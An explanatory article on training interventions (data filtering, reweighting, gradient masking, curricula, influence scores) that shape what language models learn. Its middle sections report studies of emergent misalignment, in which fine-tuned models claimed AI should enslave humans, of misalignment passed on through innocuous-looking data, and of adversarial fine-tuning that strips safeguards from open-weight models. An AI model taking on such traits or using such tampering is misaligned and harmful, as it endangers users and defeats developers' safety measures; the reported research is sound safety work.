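# Steering what a neural network learns: interventions on data, loss, gradient, update and representation

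## One training step and the five places to intervene

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training finds useful values for the weights by repeating one step, in which the network processes some examples, a formula measures the error in its outputs, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network reproduces the patterns in its examples. The step does not distinguish the patterns that developers want from others that happen to occur with them.

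Developers can make that separation themselves by intervening at any of five levels of the step: the examples (data), the measure of error (loss), the corrections computed from that error (gradient), the way the weights change (update), or the values inside the network while it processes an example (representation).

### The training step

A training step starts with a batch, a small random sample of the training data. For a language model, each example is a passage split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task is to predict each token from the ones before it.

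In the forward pass, the network turns each token into a list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer. Each number computed along the way is an activation, and a layer's activations together are its representation of the input. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. The loss then measures the error as a single number. For language models, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the actual next token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

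The backward pass works out how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little. It relies on the chain rule of calculus. If a weight w affects an activation h, which affects an output o, which affects the loss L, then

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂o · ∂o/∂h · ∂h/∂w.

The backward pass runs from the loss towards the input, reusing each product for the layer below. It computes an activation gradient, ∂L/∂h, for each activation on each input, and a parameter gradient, ∂L/∂w, for each weight, averaged over the batch. Parameter gradients depend on activation gradients, so it matters which of them a method changes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a paper on confining chosen knowledge to weights that developers can later delete, points out that zeroing an activation gradient blocks the backward pass at that point and so changes the gradients of other weights. The other gradients stay the same if a method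 zeroes a parameter gradient instead.

The gradient points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so training moves the weights the other way. An algorithm called the optimiser turns the gradient into an update, the change made to the weights. In the simplest case, it multiplies the gradient by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. Training then repeats the process with the next batch.

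### A model with three weights

Take a passage that does correct arithmetic in pirate speech. The arithmetic is worth learning and the pirate speech is not. A model with three weights, a, b and c, all starting at 0, is small enough to follow this case by hand:

- Output 1 is a. It stands for the wanted behaviour, correct arithmetic.
- Output 2 is b + c. It stands for the unwanted behaviour, pirate speech.

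The passage shows both behaviours, so both targets are 1. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors:

L = ½ [(a − 1)² + (b + c − 1)²].

Output 2 has two weights, b and c, to represent two internal routes to the same behaviour. For example, a large network might produce pirate speech through a representation of pirates or through a more general representation of playing a character. A method that blocks only the route through b leaves the route through c open.

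At the start, both outputs are 0 and the loss is 1. The outputs are the model's only activations, and the activation gradient of each is its value minus its target, here −1. Each weight adds to its output one for one, so the parameter gradients of a, b and c are also −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, all three weights move to 0.1. Output 1 is now 0.1, output 2 is 0.2, and the loss has fallen to 0.725. The pirate speech (output 2) grows faster than the arithmetic (output 1) because two weights contribute to it. Each step removes 20% of the remaining error in output 2 and 10% of that in output 1. Ordinary training ends with a = 1 and b = c = 0.5, which makes both outputs 1 and the loss 0.

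The aim is a different state, in which output 1 is 1 and output 2 is 0. The loss there is still 0.5 and the gradients of b and c are still −1, so ordinary training would leave that state on its next step. To hold the model there, a method has to change the loss that training minimises or interfere with the descent.

### Optimisers

Subtracting the gradient times the learning rate is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD ("stochastic" because each batch is a random sample). Adam, the best-known adaptive optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight: m, of its recent gradients, and v, of their squares. The update is

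−η · m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradients are consistently small therefore moves about as far as one whose gradients are consistently large.

Adam's division of m by √v can undo an intervention. Suppose a method halves the gradients of b and c from the first step on. SGD then moves each by 0.05 instead of 0.1 on the first step. Adam, with its standard correction for averages that start at zero, still moves each by 0.1, because m and √v halve together.

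*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026) calls AdamW the de facto optimiser for most large language models. AdamW is Adam with a separate pull of every weight towards zero. The paper compares it with Muon, a newer optimiser that treats the gradient of each weight matrix as a whole and has outperformed AdamW in some large runs. Plain SGD has a poor record in supervised training of large language models, but *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the training signal is a reward, SGD matched or outperformed AdamW while changing fewer than 0.02% of the weights.

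### Stages of training

A language model is trained in several stages, each of which repeats the training step. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token over a very large general corpus and acquires most of its knowledge. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, pretrained models with 1.2 billion weights on about 24 billion tokens, and on about 193 billion in longer runs.

Everything after that is fine-tuning in the broad sense, meaning further training of a model that already has general abilities. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss but replaces the corpus with a much smaller set of prompts with good answers, so that the model learns to imitate the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Zhao and colleagues used 35,000 mathematics problems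 for this stage and had the model write four answers to each. Because the model produces much of the training data during training, nobody can inspect that data beforehand.

Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and compute. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them. It replaces a layer's weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and B has 8 columns (a "rank" of 8), LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

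### One example teaches many things

The pirate passage comes from Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay by Thomas McGrath. The company works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. McGrath splits the gradient from a text in which a model does basic arithmetic while speaking like a pirate into components that a person can read.

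The split relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts on which it is active. For each feature and each token, Goodfire takes the inner product of the feature's direction with the activation gradient and multiplies it by the feature's strength on that token. The average over all tokens is the feature's score:

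score of feature i = average over tokens t of fᵢ(t) · ⟨dᵢ, g(t)⟩.

Here fᵢ is the feature's strength, dᵢ is its direction, and g is the activation gradient. The product estimates how much the feature's presence adds to the loss. If it is negative, a stronger feature would lower the loss, so training pushes the feature up.

Arithmetic and pirate speech both turn up in the decomposition, and so do less obvious things. The gradient also strengthens features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases that begin with "So". Neither has much to do with the reason for training on the text. McGrath calls learning of this kind "all-or-nothing": the developer accepts every one of these changes or rejects the whole example. (Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, he writes, because the model finds a way around the deletion.)

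McGrath calls the example a toy and the method somewhat hacky. The method also gives a score of zero to any feature that is inactive on the text, even one that longer training would activate, because it multiplies by the feature's current strength. Still, it provides information that the loss, a single number, does not.

The side effects can be far worse than a change in manner of speaking. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Jan Betley and his co-authors first reported it in February 2025, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of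 the time on new prompts. It also began to recommend illegal acts and assert that AI should enslave humans, in reply to harmless questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of such questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the later GPT-4.1, the share was about 50%.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code but added context in which the user asked for it, for example for a security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. The answers to imitate were the same in both runs, so the difference in what the models learned came from the added context. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends more on the intent the examples seem to reveal in the assistant than on the code itself.

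These percentages depend heavily on the questions, so a model can look sound on one questionnaire and fail on another. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across evaluation questions. Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers when they asked for replies in a format close to the training data.

Developers could perhaps find and remove insecure code by reading the training data, but the cause of a problem is not always visible to a reader. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers discarded every sequence that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned.

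Stopping early does not look like an easy solution either. Betley and colleagues tested an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, every 10 steps during fine-tuning. Models trained on insecure code and those trained on secure code began to differ in alignment after about 40 steps. Their skill at the coding task had started to diverge sooner and kept improving, so a developer who stopped at step 40 would lose some of that skill.

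### Where each level enters

The five levels follow the order of the computation, except that representation, the last in the usual listing, already enters during the forward pass.

The first place to intervene is the data, before the network has computed anything. One method is token filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained a classifier to find individual medical tokens in a pretraining corpus and kept the models from learning to predict them. They aimed to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as biology.

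Representation-level methods change a network's activations while it processes an example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes one such method, called preventative steering. The developer finds the direction in activation space that corresponds to an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy, and adds it to the activations during training. Because the added direction already supplies the trait, training shifts the weights less toward producing it. The developer stops adding the direction when training ends.

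A loss-level method changes the quantity that training minimises. The most common one adds a KL penalty, a term that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, which is a frozen copy from before fine-tuning. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical pipeline after pretraining as maximising a reward under this penalty.

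Gradient-level methods leave the loss unchanged and edit its derivatives. *Beyond Data Filtering* uses Selective Gradient Masking, which divides the weights into one part for general knowledge and another for knowledge that developers want to remove. When a training example contains knowledge they want to remove, the method sets the gradients of the general part to zero, so the example can change only the removable part. After training, the developers set the removable part to zero.

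The update is the last place to intervene before the weights change. LoRA intervenes here by restricting the total change in a weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices. Developers usually choose it to save memory and compute, but the restriction also affects what the model can learn.

The borders between these levels are conventions. In one version of token filtering, Rathi and Radford keep the medical tokens in the model's input but remove their gradients from the backward pass. We can describe this as filtering data, deleting terms from the loss or zeroing part of the gradient, and the weights change in the same way under each description. In the three-weight model, for example, withholding the target for output 2 deletes the second term of the loss, which makes the gradients of b and c zero. In the other version, Rathi and Radford also replace each medical token with a placeholder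 to remove it from the model's input, which only a change to the data can do.

Other papers classify interventions differently. Barez and colleagues sort interventions during training into data, architecture and activations, and they count gradient routing, which includes gradient masking, as a change of architecture. LoRA could also count as one, since it adds matrices to the network. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish data, input, representation and loss, and argue that methods at all four places implement one principle. Their "input" category covers instructions added to the prompt during training, which a five-level scheme can treat as altered data.

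Whether zeroing a weight's gradient also stops its update depends on the optimiser. Under plain SGD, the update is the gradient times a constant, so setting either the gradient or the update to zero freezes the weight. Adam uses a running average that still includes earlier gradients, so a weight whose gradient drops to zero mid-training keeps changing for a number of steps. To freeze it immediately, a developer has to block the update itself.

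## Data: choosing what the model is trained on

The most direct way to keep a network from learning something is to leave it out of the training data. Developers can delete whole documents or single tokens, change how much each example counts, or add examples that counteract the unwanted ones. The rest of the training step stays the same.

In the three-weight model, dropping the whole pirate passage leaves both outputs at 0, so the model learns neither arithmetic (output 1) nor pirate speech (output 2). Masking only the target for output 2 gives outputs of 1 and 0. This is better because the model still learns arithmetic, but it requires knowing which part of the passage is pirate speech. In a corpus of billions of tokens, finding those parts takes most of the effort.

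### Building a filter

The first step is to define the forget data, which the model should not learn from, and the retain data, which it should. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They wanted to preserve knowledge of biology, which is not easy to separate from medicine. They defined medicine to include physiology, virology and neurology, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy.

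The next step is to label a sample of text. A large language model can easily label documents, but labels for single tokens are harder to get, so Rathi and Radford took them from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of feature dictionary that Goodfire used to read gradients. Language models described each feature and picked out the medical ones. The researchers discarded features with poor descriptions, which left 600. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then spread the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. Spreading matters for phrases such as "insert the catheter", where only the last word is medical by itself.

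Running the autoencoder over the whole corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used the labelled sample to train a classifier that takes less. A word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security, and the context that shows which may come after it. They therefore trained two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and fitted a linear classifier to their combined activations. The classifier gives every token in the corpus a probability of being medical. The developer then sets a threshold and removes every token whose probability is above it.

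### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of removed tokens that are forget data. Recall is the share of all forget tokens that the filter removes. Suppose the forget data are the 100 medical tokens in a set of 1,000. A strict threshold might remove 60 tokens, 57 of them medical, for a precision of 95% and a recall of 57%. A looser threshold might remove 180 tokens, 95 of them medical. Recall rises to 95%, but precision falls to 53% because 85 of the removed tokens are harmless.

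Rathi and Radford set the threshold that gave the highest F1 score, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Their classifier reached 0.894 on held-out web text, where 1 is perfect. A classifier built on ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose text model, reached 0.812.

Whether a filter removes whole documents or individual tokens affects the same trade-off. Only about 23% of the documents in Rathi and Radford's corpus contained no medical tokens, so a document filter has to either leave in some medical text or delete most documents. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. To compare the two methods, they trained models with 521 million parameters on filtered corpora, removing from 3% to 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, the models trained with token filtering had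 a lower loss on biology text than those trained with document filtering.

Labelling errors are costly. When Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective, though further errors added less damage. A low threshold can partly rescue a bad classifier: it removes nearly all the medical text and leaves some of everything else, from which a large enough model can still learn the retained subjects. The price is a somewhat higher loss across the board. Labels can also be coarse. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents filtered only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. (Gradient masking tries to tolerate missing labels by another route.)

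### Masking a token or replacing it

Once the classifier has chosen the tokens, there are two ways to remove them. Loss masking gives each token a mask m, which is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for the others, and trains on

L = − Σₜ mₜ · log p(token t | earlier tokens).

The classifier sets mₜ before training and independently of the model, so this is an intervention on data, even though it is applied in the backward pass.

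Masked tokens remain in the input, so the harmless words after them still have a coherent context. But the loss on those later words sends gradients back through the activations at the medical tokens, and the network may learn something about medicine that way. Replacing each medical token with a placeholder prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

### What filtering did to the models

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. For each filtered model, they estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text:

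slowdown = compute of the filtered model / compute of an unfiltered model with equal medical loss.

For the largest model, token replacement caused a slowdown of about 7,000-fold, and document filtering caused one of about 30-fold. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

The exact figure of 7,000 is somewhat uncertain because it implies a comparison with a model well below the reported size range. The models were trained on data in proportion to their size, so compute grows roughly with the square of the parameter count. The medical loss of the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model therefore matches that of an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. Even a large error in this estimate would not close the gap between filtering tokens and filtering documents.

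Capability tests gave similar results. After further training on multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Models with token filtering did slightly worse on biology and no worse on other subjects. In free-form answers to common health questions, correctness fell at least tenfold; one model's answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism.

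Filtering also works better when it starts early. In models of up to 521 million parameters, a loss mask introduced 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than one used from the beginning. A developer who filters only the last part of the corpus to save labour loses most of the benefit.

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model that knows no medicine can still learn to refuse medical questions, since it might not recognise them. They trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token replacement refused held-out health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model with document filtering generalised badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often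 as medical ones.

Their explanation is that the refusal task only requires a model to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This is supported by a further test, in which classifiers that read the activations of small token-filtered models could separate medical from other text but were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease than classifiers that read an unfiltered model. A developer could therefore teach a token-filtered model to refuse medicine as a whole but would struggle to make it permit one branch and refuse another.

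### Filtering at a larger scale

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents about biological threats out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They were concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. Safeguards added after pretraining tend to fail within a few hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

Their filter first passes every document with fewer than two suspicious terms from a keyword list, which covers more than 90% of the corpus, and a classifier then checks the rest. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training. The researchers also trained a model with a cruder filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list caught, about 8% of the pretraining corpus. They trained all models on 550 billion tokens.

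The filtered models scored at about chance on biothreat questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and they showed no clear loss in other subjects. To test resistance to tampering, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biothreats. The filtered models withstood this better than models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on harmful text. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on biothreat questions.

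The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They expect attackers to be limited by a lack of good data rather than by computing power. The text used in this attack came with a benchmark that cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would presumably be harder to assemble.

The results for smaller models are less encouraging. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until the loss matched that of the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, a document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much of this text as a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method applied after pretraining. The factor was 3 for loss masking and 13 for token replacement, almost nine times the factor for document filtering.

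*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which is mainly about adding active suppression to filtering, found a smaller gap between token replacement and document filtering in models of 113 million to just over 1 billion parameters. Undoing token replacement took only 1.3 to 2.2 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering, with the largest ratio in the largest model. In that model, fine-tuning on about 0.1 million tokens of medical papers undid document filtering, and 0.23 million undid token replacement. The model had been pretrained on roughly 20 billion tokens.

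These amounts are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in the biothreat experiment, but the two experiments measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the average loss on medical papers matched the unfiltered model's. A model can probably lower that loss quickly by learning the papers' style and vocabulary. The biothreat benchmark tests particular facts, which take longer to learn. Whether filtering resists tampering therefore depends on what the attacker wants to recover.

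### What removal does not reach

Filtering the training data keeps knowledge out of a model's weights, but a user can still supply that knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from biology abstracts and tested the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the supplied text, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defences the researchers tried withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

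Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies from 2025 that filtered out toxic and harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked models from one of these studies and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. They hypothesize that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge and can arise from almost any text. This fits the results so far, and it suggests that a filter for insecure code would be a weak defence against emergent misalignment from other sources.

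Removing text also affects what a model learns from the text that stays. If the number of training tokens is fixed, deleting one subject gives every other subject a larger share. To account for this in one of their models, O'Brien and colleagues replaced deleted documents with ones the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science about the same. Glarou and Jaggi measured the effect on neighbouring subjects. Their document-filtered models had a slightly lower loss than unfiltered ones on the kind of text the filter keeps, but at all four model sizes they had a higher loss on the correct answers to biology questions.

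A filtered model can also replace the missing knowledge with something wrong that it learned from the remaining text. When Rathi and Radford asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the unfiltered model described symptoms. All three filtered models defined a cold by low temperatures, evidently because they had learned the word from texts about weather.

### Changing the weight of examples and adding new ones

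Reweighting gives each example i a weight wᵢ, and training minimises Σ wᵢ · Lᵢ, where Lᵢ is the loss on example i. A weight of 2 counts the example twice, and a weight of 0 deletes it, so deletion is the extreme case of reweighting.

Giving an example a small weight has much less effect than giving it a weight of 0. If the pirate-speech term in the three-weight model has a weight of one half, each step removes 10% of the remaining error in output 2 instead of 20%. Output 2 still ends at 1, because nothing in the data pushes it toward another value. Real training stops long before every error is gone, so the slower pace matters there, but the example still pushes the model in the same direction.

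Counter-examples supply the opposition. Suppose the developer adds k passages of plain arithmetic, with a target of 1 for output 1 and 0 for output 2. The part of the loss that concerns output 2, which we can call y, is then

½ (y − 1)² + k · ½ y².

Its derivative, (y − 1) + ky, is zero at y = 1/(1 + k). One counter-example halves the pirate speech and nine reduce it to a tenth, but no finite number removes it. Lowering the pirate passage's weight, w, reduces the pirate speech further, since output 2 settles at w/(w + k). This model cannot distinguish between passages, so its output is a compromise between them. A large network could learn to talk like a pirate in some contexts and plainly in others.

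Developers also increase the share of training data on a subject to teach a model more about it. O'Brien and colleagues ended pretraining with 50 billion tokens in which instructive and specialised text was more common than earlier in training. The gains can be small. Rathi and Radford trained the language models behind their classifier on data that was half medical papers. The classifier's F1 score rose from 0.830 to 0.834 on one test set and fell from 0.880 to 0.877 on the other.

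Adding counter-examples can also backfire. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite their biothreat documents with false content, subtly wrong in one version and blatantly wrong in another. They mixed these documents into the last phase of pretraining, expecting that wrong beliefs would be harder to undo than ignorance. The false documents did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions. The researchers suspect that the text familiarised the models with biology enough for them to guess better on multiple-choice tests. They also suspect that the documents did not instil a coherent false belief because they were written one at a time, without a common story.

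### Traits in data that looks unrelated

Every filter described so far checks the content of the data, but in subliminal learning a trait passes from one model (the teacher) to another (the student) through data that has no visible connection with the trait. Alex Cloud and co-authors reported this in 2025, and their experiments included the misaligned model that passed on its misalignment through sequences of numbers. In a milder version, they told the teacher that it loved owls and had it write numbers. After training on these numbers, students named the owl as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often.

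A model can also learn a preference from ordinary prose about unrelated subjects. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a certain animal and then to paraphrase sentences that had nothing to do with animals. A second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and copies of GPT-4.1 nano were fine-tuned on the rest. When the animal was the dolphin, these copies preferred it 19 percentage points more often than copies trained on paraphrases from a model that hadn't been told to love an animal. The difference was 11 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

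Gisler and colleagues then had the teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrase insults to dolphins. The student trained on the paraphrases still showed an 18-point rise in its preference for dolphins. A developer reading that data would have expected the preference to fall, so neither a content filter nor counter-examples of this kind would have helped. But the experiment used the same model as teacher and student, and evidence for transfer between different models is mixed.

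The effect may also be less general than these results suggest. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the number experiment on open models using LoRA, which trains a small addition to frozen weights, and varied its rank. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. A Qwen model fine-tuned with rank-32 LoRA on numbers generated by a model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training. With an empty prompt, it mentioned them in 13%, close to the 9% measured before fine-tuning. When Nief and colleagues switched off the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the effect disappeared.

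This suggests that accidental transfer is fragile in open models. It is unclear whether the same is true of the OpenAI models, where the effect has been strongest, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. For now, the sensible precaution is to check both the data and the model that wrote it.

### Selecting data by its estimated influence

If a developer cannot tell what effect an example will have by reading it, they can try to calculate the effect. Influence methods compare the parameter gradient of a training example z with that of a query q, a sample of the behaviour in question. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on z also makes the behaviour in q more likely.

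The simplest score is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. At the start of training, the pirate passage has the gradient (−1, −1, −1) for a, b and c, and a query that shows only pirate speech has (0, −1, −1). Their cosine is 2/√6, or about 0.82. This score mixes the passage's two targets. If we score them separately, the arithmetic target gets 0 and the pirate target gets 1.

A more elaborate score is the influence function,

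influence(z, q) = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(q),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It corrects for the fact that the loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others. A large model has far too many weights for anyone to compute H, so practical methods approximate it. EK-FAC is one such approximation.

Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested these scores on the animal experiment with three open models and three animals for each. They compared the scores with a strong benchmark, divergence tokens, which are the few positions where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. Finding these tokens requires access to several such teachers, which a developer working with unknown data would not have.

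For a preference for dogs in a Qwen model, the 10% of tokens that EK-FAC ranked highest produced the same effect as the whole dataset, but for a preference for elephants in the same model, the ranking was much less informative. Across all nine combinations, EK-FAC's token-level signal was useful but usually weaker than that of divergence tokens. Cosine scores showed no significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

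Dropping whole samples worked less well than masking tokens. On OLMo-3-7B, the largest of the three models, no method for ranking samples did better than noise except in the case of dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for why a method succeeded in one case and failed in another.

Another obstacle is the extra work this method requires. Weckbecker and colleagues computed the gradients on a model that had already acquired the bias, and their queries named the favourite animal. A developer who followed the same procedure would have to train a model on the suspect data, notice the unwanted trait, score every example against it and then train again.

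## Data: the order of training examples

The order in which a network trains on the same examples can change its final weights. In the three-weight model, suppose half the data give output 2 (pirate speech) a target of 1 and the other half give it a target of 0. If the model trains to zero error on the first half and then on the second, output 2 ends at 0. The reverse order gives 1. Mixing the halves equally in every batch gives 0.5, the same value that one counter-example per pirate passage produced.

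Developers usually shuffle their data, which mixes the examples almost evenly throughout training. Researchers have tried deliberate orderings for decades, with inconsistent results. In recent experiments, researchers traced part of this inconsistency to the learning rate.

### Curriculum learning

Curriculum learning trains a model on easy examples first and adds harder ones later. Jeffrey Elman argued for "starting small" in 1993, and Yoshua Bengio and co-authors set out the method in its usual form in 2009. It needs a score s(x) for the difficulty of each example x and a pacing function g(t) for the number of examples in use at step t. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, give an algorithm that works roughly as follows:

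1. Compute s(x) for every example and sort the examples from easiest to hardest.
2. At step t, take the first g(t) examples in the sorted list.
3. Draw a random batch from these examples and carry out an ordinary training step.
4. Return to step 2 with the next value of t.

A linear pacing function, for example, is

g(t) = N · min(1, b + (1 − b) · t / (aT)),

where N is the number of examples, T is the number of training steps, b is the fraction of the data in use at the start, and a is the fraction of training after which all the data are in use. With 1,000 examples, b = 0.2 and a = 0.5, training starts on the 200 easiest examples. It uses 600 a quarter of the way through and all 1,000 from the halfway point.

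Bengio and co-authors decided by hand what counted as easy. They trained an image classifier on regular shapes before more varied ones, and a language model on the most frequent words before rarer ones. In self-paced learning, which M. Pawan Kumar and co-authors introduced in 2010, the current loss of the model in training sets the order. Each example i has a weight vᵢ of 0 or 1, and training minimises

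Σ vᵢ · Lᵢ − λ · Σ vᵢ

over both the network's weights and the values of vᵢ. If we hold the network fixed, the minimum has vᵢ = 1 for every example with a loss below λ and vᵢ = 0 for the rest. Raising λ during training admits harder examples. Self-paced learning is therefore a form of reweighting in which the weights of the examples change as the model learns.

### Early results with image classifiers

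Wu and colleagues trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to test whether curricula help. They scored an image's difficulty by how consistently models trained without it classified it correctly. On two standard datasets, they combined 180 pacing functions with three orders: easy first, hard first and random. The training set still grew over time in the random order, which separated the effect of the order from that of the growing set.

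The best of 540 variants will beat an average run by luck alone, so Wu and colleagues also ran standard training 540 times and compared the best results from the two sets of runs. With 100 passes through the data, no order or pacing function was significantly better than standard training, and random order did as well as easy-first order.

Easy-first order did help when training lasted only five passes over the data, and it helped more with a single pass. It also helped by a large margin when between 20% and 80% of the labels were shuffled. But at noise levels of 20% and 60%, the best pacing functions never introduced the mislabelled images, so the curriculum was filtering them out.

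Language models are usually pretrained on noisy text with few repetitions, which is closer to the conditions in which curricula helped.

### Why order can matter

The order of training examples doesn't affect the final state if the loss has a single minimum and training on the full mixture continues until it reaches that minimum. Large networks have many minima, and early examples can influence which one training reaches. Suppose the three-weight model first trains on passages that use only the route through b to pirate speech. This brings b to 1. Later passages that use both routes then produce no error, so c stays at 0. A model trained only on the later passages would end with b and c at 0.5. Both models fit the later passages perfectly, but if a developer disables the route through b, the first stops talking like a pirate and the second still does so at half strength.

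In practice, training also stops before the loss reaches a minimum. Training time is limited, so using it on examples that are too hard or too noisy leaves less for the others. Later examples can also overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

How much later examples overwrite earlier ones depends on the learning rate. If the opening example is rerun with only ten steps on each half of the data and a learning rate of 0.1, output 2 rises to 0.89 on the first half and falls to 0.10 on the second. If the learning rate drops to 0.01 for the second half, output 2 falls only to 0.73, so the early data have more influence on the result than the late data.

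Developers lower the learning rate to reduce noise. If the three-weight model receives the two targets alternately, one per step, output 2 keeps jumping between 0.44 and 0.56 at a learning rate of 0.1. At 0.01, it stays within about 0.005 of 0.5. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) explains the same effect in large models with the picture of a river valley. At a high learning rate, the model moves quickly along the river while bouncing between the slopes. When the rate falls, the model settles towards the bottom and the loss drops quickly.

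### Ordered pretraining data

Several recent projects have sorted pretraining text by simple measures of difficulty. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2026) reports that curricula reached the performance of ordinary training in 18% to 45% fewer steps during the early and middle phases. Using a curriculum as a warm-up before random sampling gave lasting improvements of up to 3.5%. The most useful measures were how well a text compresses, how varied its vocabulary is and how easy it is to read.

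Word statistics are less useful for ordering technical text. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, sorted general text by lexical complexity in a 0.99-trillion-token training stage. It left code and mathematics out of the sorting because surface statistics there mostly reflect boilerplate. The model improved on code and mathematics but did slightly worse on general text, by 0.03 to 0.09 bits per byte.

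Negative results are also common. *Level Up* (2026) notes that a variety of curricula failed to beat the baseline in the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on amounts of text closer to what a child encounters. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three linguistic curricula on Pythia models and found that the models went through the same phases of learning under all four. The curricula made training more stable for the smaller models, but the difference shrank as the models got larger. Sorting by linguistic difficulty also sorted the text by source, so the experiment could not separate the effects of difficulty and source.

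### Good data and a falling learning rate

Many developers order data by quality instead. They train on ordinary web text first and save the scarce, carefully chosen text for the end, a phase called mid-training. This should reduce forgetting, but it means the model trains on the best data when the learning rate is lowest.

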